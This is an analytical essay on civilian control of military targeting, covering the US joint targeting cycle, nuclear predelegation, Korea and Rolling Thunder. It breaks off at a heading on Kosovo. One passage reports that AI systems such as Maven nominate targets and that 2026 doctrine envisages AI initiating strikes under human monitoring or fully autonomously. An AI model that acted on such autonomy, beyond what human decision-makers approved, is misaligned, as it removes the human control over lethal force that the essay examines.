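# Civilian control of military targeting and delegated decisions in the nuclear age

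## Who decides what is struck, and who may delegate it

Civilian control of the military is the rule that political leaders outside the armed forces have the final say over military policy and the use of force. In the United States it rests on the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander-in-chief. The rule is much harder to apply to targeting, which means choosing what to strike, when and with what, than to the decision to go to war. A large air campaign can involve thousands of targets, and no president or minister can examine each one. Leaders therefore have to delegate some of their authority to people lower in the chain of command, or to a machine that carries out a decision within set limits. States have argued since 1945 over how much delegation is safe, first because of nuclear weapons and more recently because of software that finds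 targets faster than people can.

### One target, from nomination to damage assessment

The American procedure is set out in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on targeting for operations that involve more than one armed service. The Pentagon revised the manual in September 2024 and April 2026, but the 2018 edition is the latest available to the public, according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report carried in The Straits Times. The central figure in the procedure is the joint force commander, who is in charge of the whole operation, including the commanders of its air, land and sea components.

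Suppose the target is a fuel depot supplying enemy airfields. Before anyone looks at the depot, the president and the secretary of defense have issued strategic guidance. The joint force commander has turned that guidance into objectives, priorities and a statement of what forces may do to which targets, and has specified which approvals subordinates may give. Analysts then study the enemy's fuel supply as a system. They ask how much the depot contributes, how long repairs would take and what reserves the enemy holds elsewhere, since destroying the depot achieves little if those reserves would last for months. If the depot looks worthwhile, they nominate it for further development and open an electronic folder on it.

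Intelligence agencies may then vet the target, checking whether the depot is what the analysts think it is and whether civilians also depend on it. Vetting is optional because the agencies could not cope with every target, and the commander may strike a target despite their doubts. Validation is a stricter test, in which a board, advised by a military lawyer, checks the depot against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A depot that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some limit applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Hospitals, schools and the embassies of countries outside the war belong on a no-strike list, which the manual keeps separate from the target lists.

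Next, a component commander nominates the depot for attack in a particular period, and staff merge all nominations into one ranked list. Planners choose suitable weapons and estimate the harm to civilians. If the expected harm exceeds a threshold for the region, the case goes to the secretary of defense or the president. Otherwise the joint force commander approves, rejects or amends the ranked list, unless a subordinate holds delegated authority to do so. Units receive their orders, confirm that they have found the depot and that striking it still serves the plan, and attack. Afterwards, assessors judge the damage to the depot, the performance of the weapons and any harm to civilians, and they recommend whether to strike again.

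For fleeting targets, such as a missile launcher on a truck, the Joint Chiefs of Staff manual prescribes a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Legal and policy checks still apply, but they fall within the "target" step and may have to be done very quickly. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can perform the whole sequence alone, with much less coordination and approval from above. The manual also recommends that the command post with the best information and a direct line to the crews hold the authority to strike. Authority is delegated mostly because time is short, so the commander influences these strikes through earlier guidance on priorities and acceptable risk.

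The US military now uses machines in the early steps of this process. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones and radar and automatically identifies possible targets. US forces used it in thousands of strikes on Iran within three weeks in early 2026, according to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian account of Reuters reporting. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson puts its capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before engineers added large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). On the official account, the system plays a large part in nominating targets but no part in approving them. The US military maintains that commanders make the final decision, and Palantir says that people select and approve the targets.

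### Four decisions

People who disagree about who "controls" a strike are often talking about different decisions: whether to use force at all, which targets are allowed, whether to strike a given target, and when to fire. A president can order an air campaign without choosing to bomb a particular fuel depot, and the pilot who bombs it did not make either decision.

Under any version of civilian control, political leaders decide whether to use force. They can also set rules that determine which targets are allowed, without reviewing individual targets themselves. Rules of engagement are orders that state when, where and against whom the military may use force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe them as the means by which the president, the secretary of defense and operational commanders regulate armed force in line with policy and law. Political leaders can also restrict targeting through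 a no-strike list. In a reservation printed in NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), Germany describes the list as entities that the North Atlantic Council, NATO's political decision-making body, has designated as protected. Germany adds that an entity may be listed for policy reasons alone, so attacking it would not always break the law, which means that political leaders can use the list to forbid lawful strikes.

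Civilian leaders can also loosen the rules. At a press conference on the Iran campaign in March 2026, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that American forces were fighting with "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement". The quotation comes from an openly hostile article in The New Republic, *Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating*, and a boast to reporters is poor evidence of what the written rules allowed. But Hegseth was a civilian, and civilian control gives officials like him the authority to set limits without requiring those limits to be strict.

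A commander usually decides whether to strike a particular target, except in the cases already described, where expected harm to civilians is high. A crew or an operator normally decides when to fire, and a machine can most easily take over this decision. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until that person approves each action, *on the loop* if the person can watch the system and stop it, and *out of the loop* if the person has no part in it once it is running. The Pentagon's revised doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg's reporters read, describes current practice as in the loop. It envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones.

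Saying that a person is "in the loop" is unclear unless one specifies which decision that person makes. An operator who launches a homing missile at a chosen warship is in the loop when selecting the target, but not during the missile's last seconds of flight. The US directive on autonomous weapons therefore distinguishes weapons mainly by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target.

Much of the argument over who should hold each decision concerns escalation, a rise in the scale, scope or means of a conflict. Escalation is deliberate when a leader orders an act to escalate the conflict, or knowing that it will. It is inadvertent when a deliberate act escalates the conflict without anyone intending it to. For example, an air force might bomb radars to protect its own aircraft, and the enemy might conclude that an attack on its nuclear missiles is about to begin. Accidental escalation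 starts with something that no responsible authority chose, such as a malfunction, a navigation error or an unauthorised launch. A rule that only the president may approve a strike directly addresses unauthorised acts. It offers less protection against inadvertent escalation, because a president, like a general, can misjudge how the enemy will interpret a strike.

### What nuclear weapons changed

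In the conventional procedure, the president sees individual targets only in exceptional cases. For nuclear weapons, presidential involvement is the default. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Doctrine for Joint Theater Nuclear Operations* (1996), a historical manual on the use of nuclear weapons within a region, has subordinate commanders nominate targets and the regional commander request permission to use the weapons. Only the president or a successor can grant that permission, and commanders have no nuclear authority without it.

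The obvious reason is the damage one decision can do. A commander who misjudges a strike on a fuel depot can learn from the damage assessment and do better the next day, but a single nuclear weapon can destroy a city, and the enemy may retaliate before anyone has assessed the damage.

The other difficulty is the short time available for a decision. In the late 1940s bombers needed hours to reach their targets. A land-based missile can fly between Russia and the United States in about half an hour, and one fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. Detecting the attack, confirming it and reaching the president all take up part of that time.

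An enemy attack may also kill the people who are supposed to decide. The 1996 manual warns that a strike could destroy command facilities or incapacitate the staff who run them. Arms Control Today's *Civilian Control Of Nuclear Weapons* recounts that by 1950 General Curtis LeMay of the US Air Force had argued that he should be able to obtain nuclear weapons from their civilian custodians if a Soviet attack destroyed Washington. He did not get that authority, but his was an early argument for predelegation, the practice of authorising named commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. The possible loss of a leader is a reason to let the decision pass to others, even though the damage a weapon can do is a reason to keep it with one person.

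### The American beginning, 1945–1948

The first notable civilian intervention in nuclear targeting spared Kyoto, Japan's former capital. In May 1945 the committee choosing targets for the atomic bomb recommended the city, but Henry Stimson, the civilian secretary of war, removed it from the list because of its cultural importance. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, kept pressing for Kyoto, and in July Stimson secured President Harry Truman's support. Stimson wrote in his diary that destroying the city might embitter the Japanese against the United States for years after the war. The episode established that a civilian could rule out a target the planners wanted, but it did not give civilians control of the remaining choices. The strike order, which Groves wrote and Stimson approved on 25 July, listed four cities and directed the air force to drop further bombs on them as each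 became ready.

Truman played a smaller part in the decision to use the atomic bomb than is commonly believed. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, a page on the website The President and the Bomb, notes that he gave no formal written approval of the order and may not have understood that two bombs would be dropped so soon after each other. Groves later called the president's decision "one of noninterference". Under a 1943 agreement, the United States also needed Britain's consent to use the bomb against any third country.

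On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported to General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, that another bomb could be dropped in about a week. Marshall replied that no one was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet the same day that he had stopped the atomic bombing, and one member recorded him saying that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. The bombing, which would previously have continued unless the president objected, now needed his order. But the instruction covered only that bomb and its use against Japan, and made no provision for a later war.

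Congress took up the related question of who should hold the weapons. One bill would have continued the army's control of atomic research and production. Scientists from the bomb project fought it, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead gave ownership and custody to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, with a military liaison committee that came to dominate its work on weapons. The act did not specify who could order a nuclear attack. It let the president direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary", so the military could not use the bombs on its own while the commission held them. Truman handed over no more than nine complete weapons, starting in 1951. This safeguard depended on civilian custody, however, and by 1959 the armed forces held more than 80 per cent of the stockpile.

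It was still unclear who could give the order. In 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, planning the new strategic bomber force, wrote that the decision would be made at a very high level, "probably by the President". In May 1948 Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the army, asked for a ruling on whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff could act on their own initiative or whether the decision was reserved to the president or someone else. He wanted this settled so that the government would not hesitate in a sudden attack. A State Department official replied that authority could hardly lie anywhere but with the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs. *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"*, in The President and the Bomb, reads this as a sign that control by the president alone was not yet obvious. That reading is persuasive and counts against the statement in Arms Control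 Today that the authority of the president and the defense secretary "has never been in dispute".

The National Security Council answered in September 1948 with NSC 30, *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, which gave the decision to use atomic weapons in war to the "Chief Executive", meaning the president. NSC 30 deliberately left open whether, when and in what circumstances the United States would use them, on the ground that nobody could foresee the next war well enough. The council also feared that open debate might lead Soviet leaders to doubt American resolve. The armed forces were to plan on the assumption that the weapons would be available. Choosing targets remained "primarily a function of military selection", combined with a political responsibility that the paper left vague. Of the four decisions, the president gained firm control over whether to use nuclear weapons and an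 uncertain share in choosing what they would hit. NSC 30 made no arrangement for a president who was dead or out of reach, which was close to the emergency that had worried Royall.

Later papers filled in some of the procedure. In June 1952, officials were still working out how a president should obtain advice before deciding, according to a staff study in Foreign Relations of the United States (1952). Under a memorandum Truman approved that September, the president would authorise the secretary of defense to use the weapons, on whatever conditions the president set, and the secretary had no veto. The President and the Bomb points out that no law reserved the decision to the president, although the White House had told the press in 1950 that only the president could authorise the bomb "by law". The arrangement rested on presidential directives, so a president could also delegate the authority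 by directive.

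## The case for keeping decisions with political leaders

NSC 30 gave the president the decision to use atomic weapons but left most decisions about targets to the armed forces. The argument that political leaders should make more of those decisions predates atomic weapons. Its best-known source is Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general whose unfinished book *On War* was published in 1832, the year after he died.

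### War as an instrument of policy

Clausewitz argued that because a government goes to war for a political purpose, that purpose should continue to govern the war after fighting begins, and purely military considerations should not take over. He thought it absurd for a cabinet to tell a general what troops he has and ask for a purely military plan, since nobody can draw up the main plans of a war without understanding the political situation.

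Nielsen (2001), in *Political Control over the Use of Force*, points out that Clausewitz defended political control as the key to winning, not as a question of values. For Clausewitz, the aim of tactics is to win a particular fight, while the aim of strategy is whatever leads to the peace the government wants. Winning a battle can therefore be a strategic mistake if it brings a new enemy into the war. The argument applies whether the political leader is a king or an elected president.

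It is less clear how far down this control should reach. Clausewitz wrote that political considerations do not decide where to post a guard or send a patrol, but that they bear on the plan of the war, the campaign and often the battle. According to the foreword to Nielsen's study, the resulting political influence "lacks a clear limit". Clausewitz also accepted that leaders can do harm when they expect military means to achieve something those means cannot. He compared such leaders to someone who speaks a foreign language badly and says things he does not intend. His remedy was for leaders to learn something about war.

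Scholars dispute how much of *On War* this idea covers. Thomas Waldman, writing in the US Army journal *Parameters*, observes that people often quote the line about war and policy out of context and take it for the whole of Clausewitz's theory. *A Clausewitz for Every Season* (The American Interest, 2007) offers a dissenting reading, in which policy is only one of three elements of war, alongside violent passion and chance. If that reading is right, a leader may hold full authority over a war and still be unable to control its course.

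### Targets as offers in a negotiation

The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Brute force takes or holds something regardless of what the enemy wants, while coercion hurts the enemy, or threatens to, so that he will give something up. Coercion works through damage still to come, so the attacker has to leave unharmed something the enemy values, such as a city. The enemy also has to understand which behaviour will bring the damage and which will prevent it.

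Military efficiency often conflicts with the political purpose of a campaign. In battle, surprise and concentration give an advantage, and a commander who holds back his reserves too long may lose. But a coercive campaign may have to go slowly while the enemy's government decides what to do. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post that reproduces long passages from a later chapter of Schelling's book, describes how General Winfield Scott halted his army outside Mexico City in 1847. Others had persuaded him that an advance might scatter the officials with whom the United States needed to negotiate. Schelling wrote that expecting Mexico to give up Texas, New Mexico and California once the Americans held its capital was "a diplomatic judgment, not a military one".

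In a limited war the two sides bargain over how to fight as well as the result. They seldom discuss the limits openly, so each side proposes them by what it attacks and what it leaves alone. Both sides have to find the limits obvious, as they would with a river, a national border or the use of no nuclear weapons at all. If a rule allowed a few nuclear weapons, the enemies would have to settle how many and how close to a village, which they could hardly do in the middle of a war.

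If choosing a target amounts to making an offer, the choice belongs with whoever conducts the bargaining, because that person knows what the government wants and would accept. This conclusion is an inference from Schelling's account. But a president can also set boundaries and let a general choose targets within them, as already happens with rules of engagement and no-strike lists. The argument therefore strongly supports political control over whole categories of target and targets close to a boundary, but gives a president little reason to approve ordinary fuel depots one by one.

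The Vietnam War exposed a weakness in the theory. In August 1964, after reports of a second North Vietnamese attack on American destroyers in the Tonkin Gulf, President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that he called "limited and fitting". Schelling thought the reprisal was well designed, though he added that the enemy's opinion of it mattered most. But the second attack almost certainly never happened, so Johnson was punishing leaders in Hanoi for something their forces had not done. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency, reached that conclusion about the attack in a study that the agency released in 2005.

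The larger bombing campaign that began in 1965 did not make North Vietnam abandon the war in the South. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon official, discussed the failure in *Coercive Diplomacy* (2002), drafted in 1970. The policy looked so much like the bargaining theorists' models that some people suspected officials of applying them, but Ellsberg thought this unlikely and traced the policy to proposals made inside the government from 1961. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2005) makes the general objection that enemies may not understand the attacker's message, and that attacks meant to hurt can strengthen hard-liners on the other side. Enemies will draw conclusions from the choice of targets whoever makes it, so the objection is not a reason to leave the choice to generals, but politicians who choose targets cannot count on being understood.

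### Leaders who questioned their generals

In *Supreme Command* (2002), the American political scientist Eliot Cohen studied four civilian leaders who won wars: Abraham Lincoln in the American Civil War, Georges Clemenceau in the First World War, Winston Churchill in the Second, and David Ben-Gurion in Israel's war of independence. All four demanded explanations from their generals and overruled or dismissed them when the answers were poor. Under Samuel Huntington's theory of military professionalism, they should instead have set a goal and left the rest to the generals. Lincoln went through several commanders before he settled on Ulysses Grant, and his War Department sent a former newspaperman, Charles Dana, to Grant's headquarters to report on him. Cohen calls this relationship an "unequal dialogue", in which both sides speak frankly and the civilian has the last word.

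Cohen's four successful cases count against the belief that political interference in operations is bound to end badly, but they cannot show that interference wins wars. Adolf Hitler, who lost his war, also overrode his generals and involved himself more and more in the details of operations, as Nielsen notes.

### How civilian control might prevent escalation

So far the argument has been about getting what a government wants from a war. The claim that civilian control prevents escalation needs more support, and it depends on a chain of four propositions:

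1. Armed forces tend to prefer offensive plans and decisive force.
2. Their operations, even routine ones, can threaten an enemy's nuclear forces without anyone intending it.
3. Civilian leaders see political stakes that commanders overlook.
4. Civilian leaders who learn of the danger in time can stop it.

Each of these is an empirical claim about how people and organisations behave, and each could fail in a particular crisis.

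The evidence that armed forces prefer to attack comes largely from 1914. In *The Ideology of the Offensive* (1984), the political scientist Jack Snyder examined the war plans of France, Germany and Russia. All three armies planned to attack at once, and all three offensives failed. Snyder attributed the preference partly to the armies' interests as organisations. An army that attacks can follow its own plan instead of reacting to the enemy's, and an offensive doctrine helps it argue for larger forces and more independence. In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* (1984), Stephen Van Evera argued that governments that believed in the advantage of striking first had a reason to mobilise quickly and little time to negotiate. But the preference is not universal, since the French army planned for a defensive war in the 1930s. Van Evera also found that many civilians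 in 1914 shared the soldiers' faith in attack, so it is doubtful that civilian control would correct the preference.

Barry Posen's *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) examines how a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union might have turned nuclear. NATO's navies would have hunted Soviet submarines, some of which carried the nuclear missiles that Moscow was keeping for retaliation. A crew tracking a submarine might not have known which kind it had found. As losses mounted, Soviet leaders might have concluded that a nuclear attack was coming, or decided to fire their missiles while they still had them. Posen could document the forces' capabilities and preparations, but his account of the Soviet reaction remains a reasoned guess because the war never took place.

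He wanted civilians to examine such plans in peacetime, but knowing about them would not always have been enough. The US Navy's Maritime Strategy, published in 1986, openly proposed attacking Soviet missile submarines during the conventional phase of a war, and John Lehman, the civilian secretary of the navy, was one of its leading advocates.

Civilians do not always see the wider stakes, or draw cautious conclusions when they do. During the 1961 Berlin crisis, President John F. Kennedy and White House officials briefly considered a limited nuclear first strike on Soviet military targets in case the confrontation turned violent, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents. Kennedy never ordered a first strike. The American Prospect (1994) describes a briefing that July at which, on its reading, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and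 others presented Kennedy with plans for a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. Kennedy asked how long citizens would have to stay in shelters, and ordered those present not to disclose even the subject of the meeting. This account relies on the magazine's interpretation of a single document, so it illustrates offensive planning but does not prove it.

Leaders may also learn of military plans too late to change them. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, apparently learned only on 31 July 1914 that the army's plan required an immediate attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège. The next day Kaiser Wilhelm II asked to send the whole army east against Russia, and General Helmuth von Moltke told him that nobody could improvise such a change. Kennedy tried to guard against late or partial information by telling the Joint Chiefs that he expected their advice to reach him "direct and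 unfiltered", in a memorandum printed in *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*. Such an instruction works only if officers recognise what the president needs to hear, and they are least likely to report operations they consider routine.

### Korea, 1950–1951

The Korean War brought President Truman and General Douglas MacArthur into open conflict over the limits of the war. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, MacArthur led the United Nations forces that drove the invaders back, and Truman then approved an advance into the North. In November, with Chinese troops already in Korea, MacArthur ordered his bombers to destroy the bridges over the Yalu River, which forms part of the border with China. The Joint Chiefs told him to wait, he protested, and Truman let him bomb only the Korean end. The bridges were an ordinary military target, but the Chinese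 half of each lay across the clearest boundary in the war.

At the end of November Chinese armies attacked in strength and forced MacArthur's troops into a long retreat. On 30 December he proposed to blockade the Chinese coast, destroy China's war industry by air and naval bombardment, bring Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan to Korea and free the Nationalists to attack the mainland. Truman's government refused because it feared that the Soviet Union would join the war, or move against Western Europe while American forces were busy in Asia.

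MacArthur took the argument to the public. In March 1951, when Truman was preparing to offer talks, MacArthur issued his own statement, which hinted at extending the war to China. On 5 April the Republican leader in the House of Representatives read out a letter in which MacArthur supported using the Nationalist troops. Truman dismissed him on 11 April. In his speech to Congress afterwards, which Nielsen quotes, MacArthur said that "War's very object is victory", the view that Clausewitz had rejected.

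On 6 April, five days before he dismissed MacArthur, Truman approved the transfer of nine nuclear cores, the parts that hold a bomb's explosive material, from the Atomic Energy Commission to the air force. Bombers then deployed to Guam in the western Pacific. The president kept the authority to use the weapons, but the transfer made the reliability of the commander in Asia more important. General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled in his memoir *A General's Life* (1983) that he had withheld a draft order from MacArthur that spring because he feared MacArthur would act on it too soon. The order would have allowed strikes on air bases in China if the enemy launched a major air attack from them.

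Truman kept the Korean War limited against General MacArthur's wishes. Schelling lists limits that held on both sides: no nuclear weapons, no attacks on Chinese or Japanese territory, and no bombing of ships at sea. It is harder to show that civilian restraint overcame military aggression, because the Joint Chiefs also opposed MacArthur's programme and supported his dismissal. No one knows whether the blockade and bombing he proposed would have brought the Soviet Union into the war.

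China's entry, the largest escalation of the Korean War, followed an advance that Truman had approved. Political leaders had chosen the advance's objective, the conquest of all of Korea. In the chapter that Isegoria reproduces, Schelling says China intervened mainly to stop American forces from achieving it, and he finds no sudden change in American conduct that provoked the intervention.

Officials in Washington also let one safeguard lapse. In September the Joint Chiefs had told MacArthur to use only South Korean troops in the provinces along the Chinese border. On 24 October he lifted the restriction himself. When the Joint Chiefs asked why, he cited military necessity, and they let his order stand, although Washington had the authority to stop him.

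### Authority that leaders do not use

Friend and Weiner (2022), in *Principals with Agency*, argue that for control to be meaningful, "civilians must exercise choice independently on a routine basis". By that standard, dismissing one general is weak evidence of control if leaders otherwise accept whatever plans other officers propose.

Friend and Weiner compared American policy disputes and found that the military's preferences prevailed even when presidents had credible alternatives from other experts. This counts against the usual explanation for deference, which is that officers know more and can withhold facts or present only the options they like. If that were the cause, presidents should have held out more often when they had outside advice. The military had a near-monopoly on expertise about special operations forces under Ronald Reagan and George W. Bush, while other experts inside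 and outside government offered alternatives on cyber operations and on Barack Obama's nuclear policy. Obama wanted to reduce the role of nuclear weapons, but after three rounds of policymaking he ended with the outcome the military favoured.

They think the most likely explanation is political. Agreeing with the generals protects a president from blame if things go badly, and opposing them is politically damaging because the public trusts them. They acknowledge that their cases rule out a lack of information as the full explanation but do not prove the political one. They also picked disputes in which civilians gave way, so the study cannot show how often that happens. It deals more with policy and military organisation than with targets in wartime. Civilians were also sometimes divided, as when Congress created a separate command for special operations over the objections of Reagan's defense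 secretary, Caspar Weinberger.

Even with those limits, the study identifies another way for the chain to fail, which better briefings would not fix. A leader may know about a dangerous operation and have the power to stop it, but decide that the consequences of overruling the generals would be too serious.

### What a leader needs to know

A political leader can question a military plan without knowing more about war than the officers do. He can ask why the plan should work, notice where the answers conflict and consult someone else. In 1947 Ben-Gurion spent weeks questioning the commanders of the Haganah, the Jewish underground army, before the war he expected. Leaders may still have good reason to defer to officers, because a president who has never planned an air campaign may forbid something necessary or order something impossible. Cohen replied that military expertise is real but less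 complete than a surgeon's. A surgeon has usually performed the same operation many times, while a general may command in only one major war, against an enemy he has never fought, and other generals will disagree with him about how to win it.

Nuclear weapons narrow the gap in experience between officers and civilians. Slocombe (2006), who was a senior civilian official in the Pentagon, observes in *Democratic Civilian Control of Nuclear Weapons* that no one has used them in war since the two bombs of 1945, so both groups have to reason from theory. But officers still know far more about whether a bomber can reach its target or an order can reach a submarine. Cohen's method also takes time. Ben-Gurion had weeks for his questions, but a president under missile attack would have only minutes, and so would have to question the plans long before an attack, while the staff were still writing them.

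## The case for leaving operations to commanders

Cohen wrote *Supreme Command* partly to answer Samuel Huntington, the American political scientist whose book *The Soldier and the State* (1957) remains the best-known defence of leaving military operations to officers. Huntington thought that a government would get both obedience and effective armed forces if it chose the nation's wars and set their aims, but let professional officers choose the means.

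### Huntington's bargain

A country needs armed forces strong enough to do anything civilians ask of them, and subordinate enough to do only what civilians authorise. In *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), the political scientist Peter Feaver calls this the basic problem of civil-military relations. Governments have often tried to solve it by tying the armed forces to a particular party, class or institution. Samuel Huntington called this *subjective* control, and thought it drew officers into politics because rival civilians would compete for the army's support.

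Huntington preferred *objective* civilian control, which the Washington Examiner's *Democracy at Arms* describes as a bargain in which civilians grant the officer corps autonomy in military affairs and officers serve any government that holds legitimate authority. He believed that civilian meddling in operations would weaken officers' professionalism, and with it their skill and obedience.

Of the four decisions in a strike, political leaders would keep the decision to use force. Commanders would decide which targets to attack and when, within any limits the government's aims required. Feaver doubts that professionalism can guarantee obedience. Huntington's theory is also hard to test because it makes obedience part of the definition of a professional. For example, General MacArthur had as much training and experience as any American officer, but a defender of the theory can say that he stopped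 acting professionally when he defied Truman.

### Orders that state a purpose

Armies divide decisions in a similar way within their own ranks. Under *mission command*, an order states what a unit should achieve and why, and the subordinate chooses how. A general might order a battalion to keep the enemy from crossing a river before Tuesday, so that another division has time to withdraw. If the enemy brings boats instead of using a bridge, the battalion's commander can move his troops without asking, because he knows what the order was for.

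The idea of leaving operations to commanders comes from the nineteenth-century Prussian army. The U.S. Army adopted it as doctrine and justified it in the 2012 edition of its manual by saying that military operations "defy orderly, efficient, and precise control". *Mission Command*, a guide to the doctrine from the military publisher The Lightning Press, gives ordinary examples: the enemy behaves unexpectedly, a route becomes impassable, or a unit uses up its supplies too fast. The officer on the spot often learns of such things first and understands them best. Headquarters gets a summary, usually late, that may omit a detail nobody thought important.

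Delay can also make permission useless. If a missile crew can drive away in 20 minutes and three offices in turn each spend ten minutes on a request to strike it, the crew will be gone before the strike is approved. A commander who sees an unknown drone cross the fence of a base also has little time to consult Washington. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced about ten separate memoranda on drones over American bases with a single policy that gives local commanders discretion to defend their airspace, according to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*.

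Armies do not always practise mission command as they describe it. General Stephen Townsend, then head of the U.S. Army's training command, admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", according to the Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. The doctrine also does not specify how much a president should delegate. A commander's order can include political limits, which subordinates are expected to respect under mission command.

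### Why leaders step in anyway

Presidents and ministers have little time for individual targets, and most say they trust their commanders. Four pressures nevertheless draw them into operations.

The most serious reason for political leaders to control targeting is fear of a wider war. A strike that makes military sense may kill another country's advisers or land close to its border, and a political leader will have to deal with that country's response. Even if the war does not widen, a government can lose its allies or its majority over pictures of a hospital bombed by mistake, however good the procedure that produced the strike.

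Better communications have made it much easier to act on these worries. Lincoln had to follow his generals by telegraph, while a modern defence secretary can watch a strike live from his office. Generals are also tempted to intervene. In *Tactical Generals* (2009), P. W. Singer, an American writer on military technology, described a four-star general who watched live drone video for two hours and then personally decided what size bomb to drop on a compound. The general thought he was using his authority well. But video shows only what the camera is pointing at, and a viewer thousands of miles away may overestimate how much he understands.

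Finally, subordinates may pass risky choices upward. An officer who approves a strike that kills civilians can lose his career, and asking for approval first lets him share the blame at little risk to himself. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because a request for guidance looks the same whether the officer wants a decision or protection. Formal thresholds, such as a limit on expected civilian deaths, also require officers to refer some strikes upward, whatever their motive.

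### Rolling Thunder and the Tuesday lunch

Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam, began in March 1965 and lasted three years and eight months. The air force and navy flew more than 350,000 combat sorties (single flights by one aircraft), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The campaign started very slowly, with one mission a week in mid-March, in the southern part of North Vietnam. The White House apparently expected quick results, according to the magazine's *Rolling Thunder*.

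Commanders in the Pacific proposed targets to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in Washington. Civilian officials in the Pentagon and the State Department then reviewed the list, and President Johnson settled the contested cases with a few advisers, usually over lunch on a Tuesday. Mark Clodfelter, a historian and air force officer, writes in *The Limits of Air Power* (1989) that they considered a target's military value, the risk to American aircrews, the likely civilian casualties and the danger of widening the war.

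The lunch lasted about two hours and was sometimes held twice a week, according to *The Tuesday Lunch* (1967), a note in the National Security Archive's collection. The note lists Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, among the members, but no serving officer. That changed late in the campaign. The Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* for a 1968 lunch lists General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as present. So for most of the campaign, McNamara spoke for the armed forces while the president chose among their targets.

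Johnson barred strikes on the port of Haiphong, where Soviet ships unloaded supplies, along with most of Hanoi and a strip 25 to 30 nautical miles deep along the Chinese border. He later released some targets in these areas, usually one at a time. Shortly before the bombing resumed in January 1966 after a pause, Rusk urged great care around Hanoi and Haiphong and McNamara recommended targets south of Hanoi, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting* on that decision. Johnson and McNamara were also reluctant to bomb anti-aircraft missile sites near Hanoi because they feared bringing China or the Soviet Union into the war, according to HistoryNet. Leaving those sites intact endangered American aircraft, which the missiles could shoot down.

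The fear of China was reasonable. Chinese armies had entered the Korean War only 15 years earlier, after American officials discounted the risk. Historians who studied Chinese records after the Cold War found that Beijing sent about 320,000 support troops to North Vietnam over several years. These troops repaired railways and operated anti-aircraft guns, but did not fight American ground forces. Nobody can say whether heavier bombing would have led China to do more.

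The bombing also had more than one purpose. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a* records four that McNamara listed in January 1966: to interrupt the movement of men and supplies, to bring about negotiations, to provide something to bargain with, and to sustain morale in South Vietnam. He proposed a gradual rise to 4,000 sorties a month. These purposes called for different targets. Planners who wanted to stop supplies would have bombed the port of Haiphong at once, but a negotiator might have spared it in order to threaten it later. Schelling's theory of coercion relies on sparing targets in this way.

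In August 1967 Senator John Stennis held hearings on the dispute, at which senior officers complained about the limits. Johnson approved additional targets just before the hearings began. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b* covers the episode under the heading "Senator Stennis Forces an Escalation". McNamara testified that the Joint Chiefs had recommended 359 fixed targets and that the president had approved 302 of them, or about 84 per cent. His critics replied that the remaining 57 included the important ones, such as the ports, and that approval of the others had come too slowly. Stennis's subcommittee sided with the officers.

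Admiral Ulysses Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, argued in *Strategy for Defeat* (1978) that gradual bombing gave North Vietnam time to disperse its supplies and build up its defences. The delay in bombing the fuel depots supports his argument. The Joint Chiefs had wanted to attack them for months before Johnson agreed in June 1966, and by then North Vietnam had moved much of its fuel into small, scattered stores.

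Clodfelter doubted that more freedom for commanders would have won the war. By his figures, communist forces in South Vietnam needed only about 34 tons of supplies a day from outside the South in 1967, which a few trucks could carry. They were mostly fighting a guerrilla war and could reduce the fighting when supplies ran short. In 1972 President Richard Nixon mined Haiphong and gave commanders more latitude, and the bombing achieved more. But by then North Vietnam was fighting with tanks and artillery, which needed far more fuel and ammunition. Nixon also wanted less than Johnson had, and he had visited Beijing that February, which made Chinese intervention less likely.

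Johnson's limits probably made the bombing less effective and more dangerous for the crews. The comparison with 1972 does not show that lifting the limits in 1965 would have defeated North Vietnam, because the kind of war and the risk from China had both changed by then.

### Kosovo: nineteen governments and a target list

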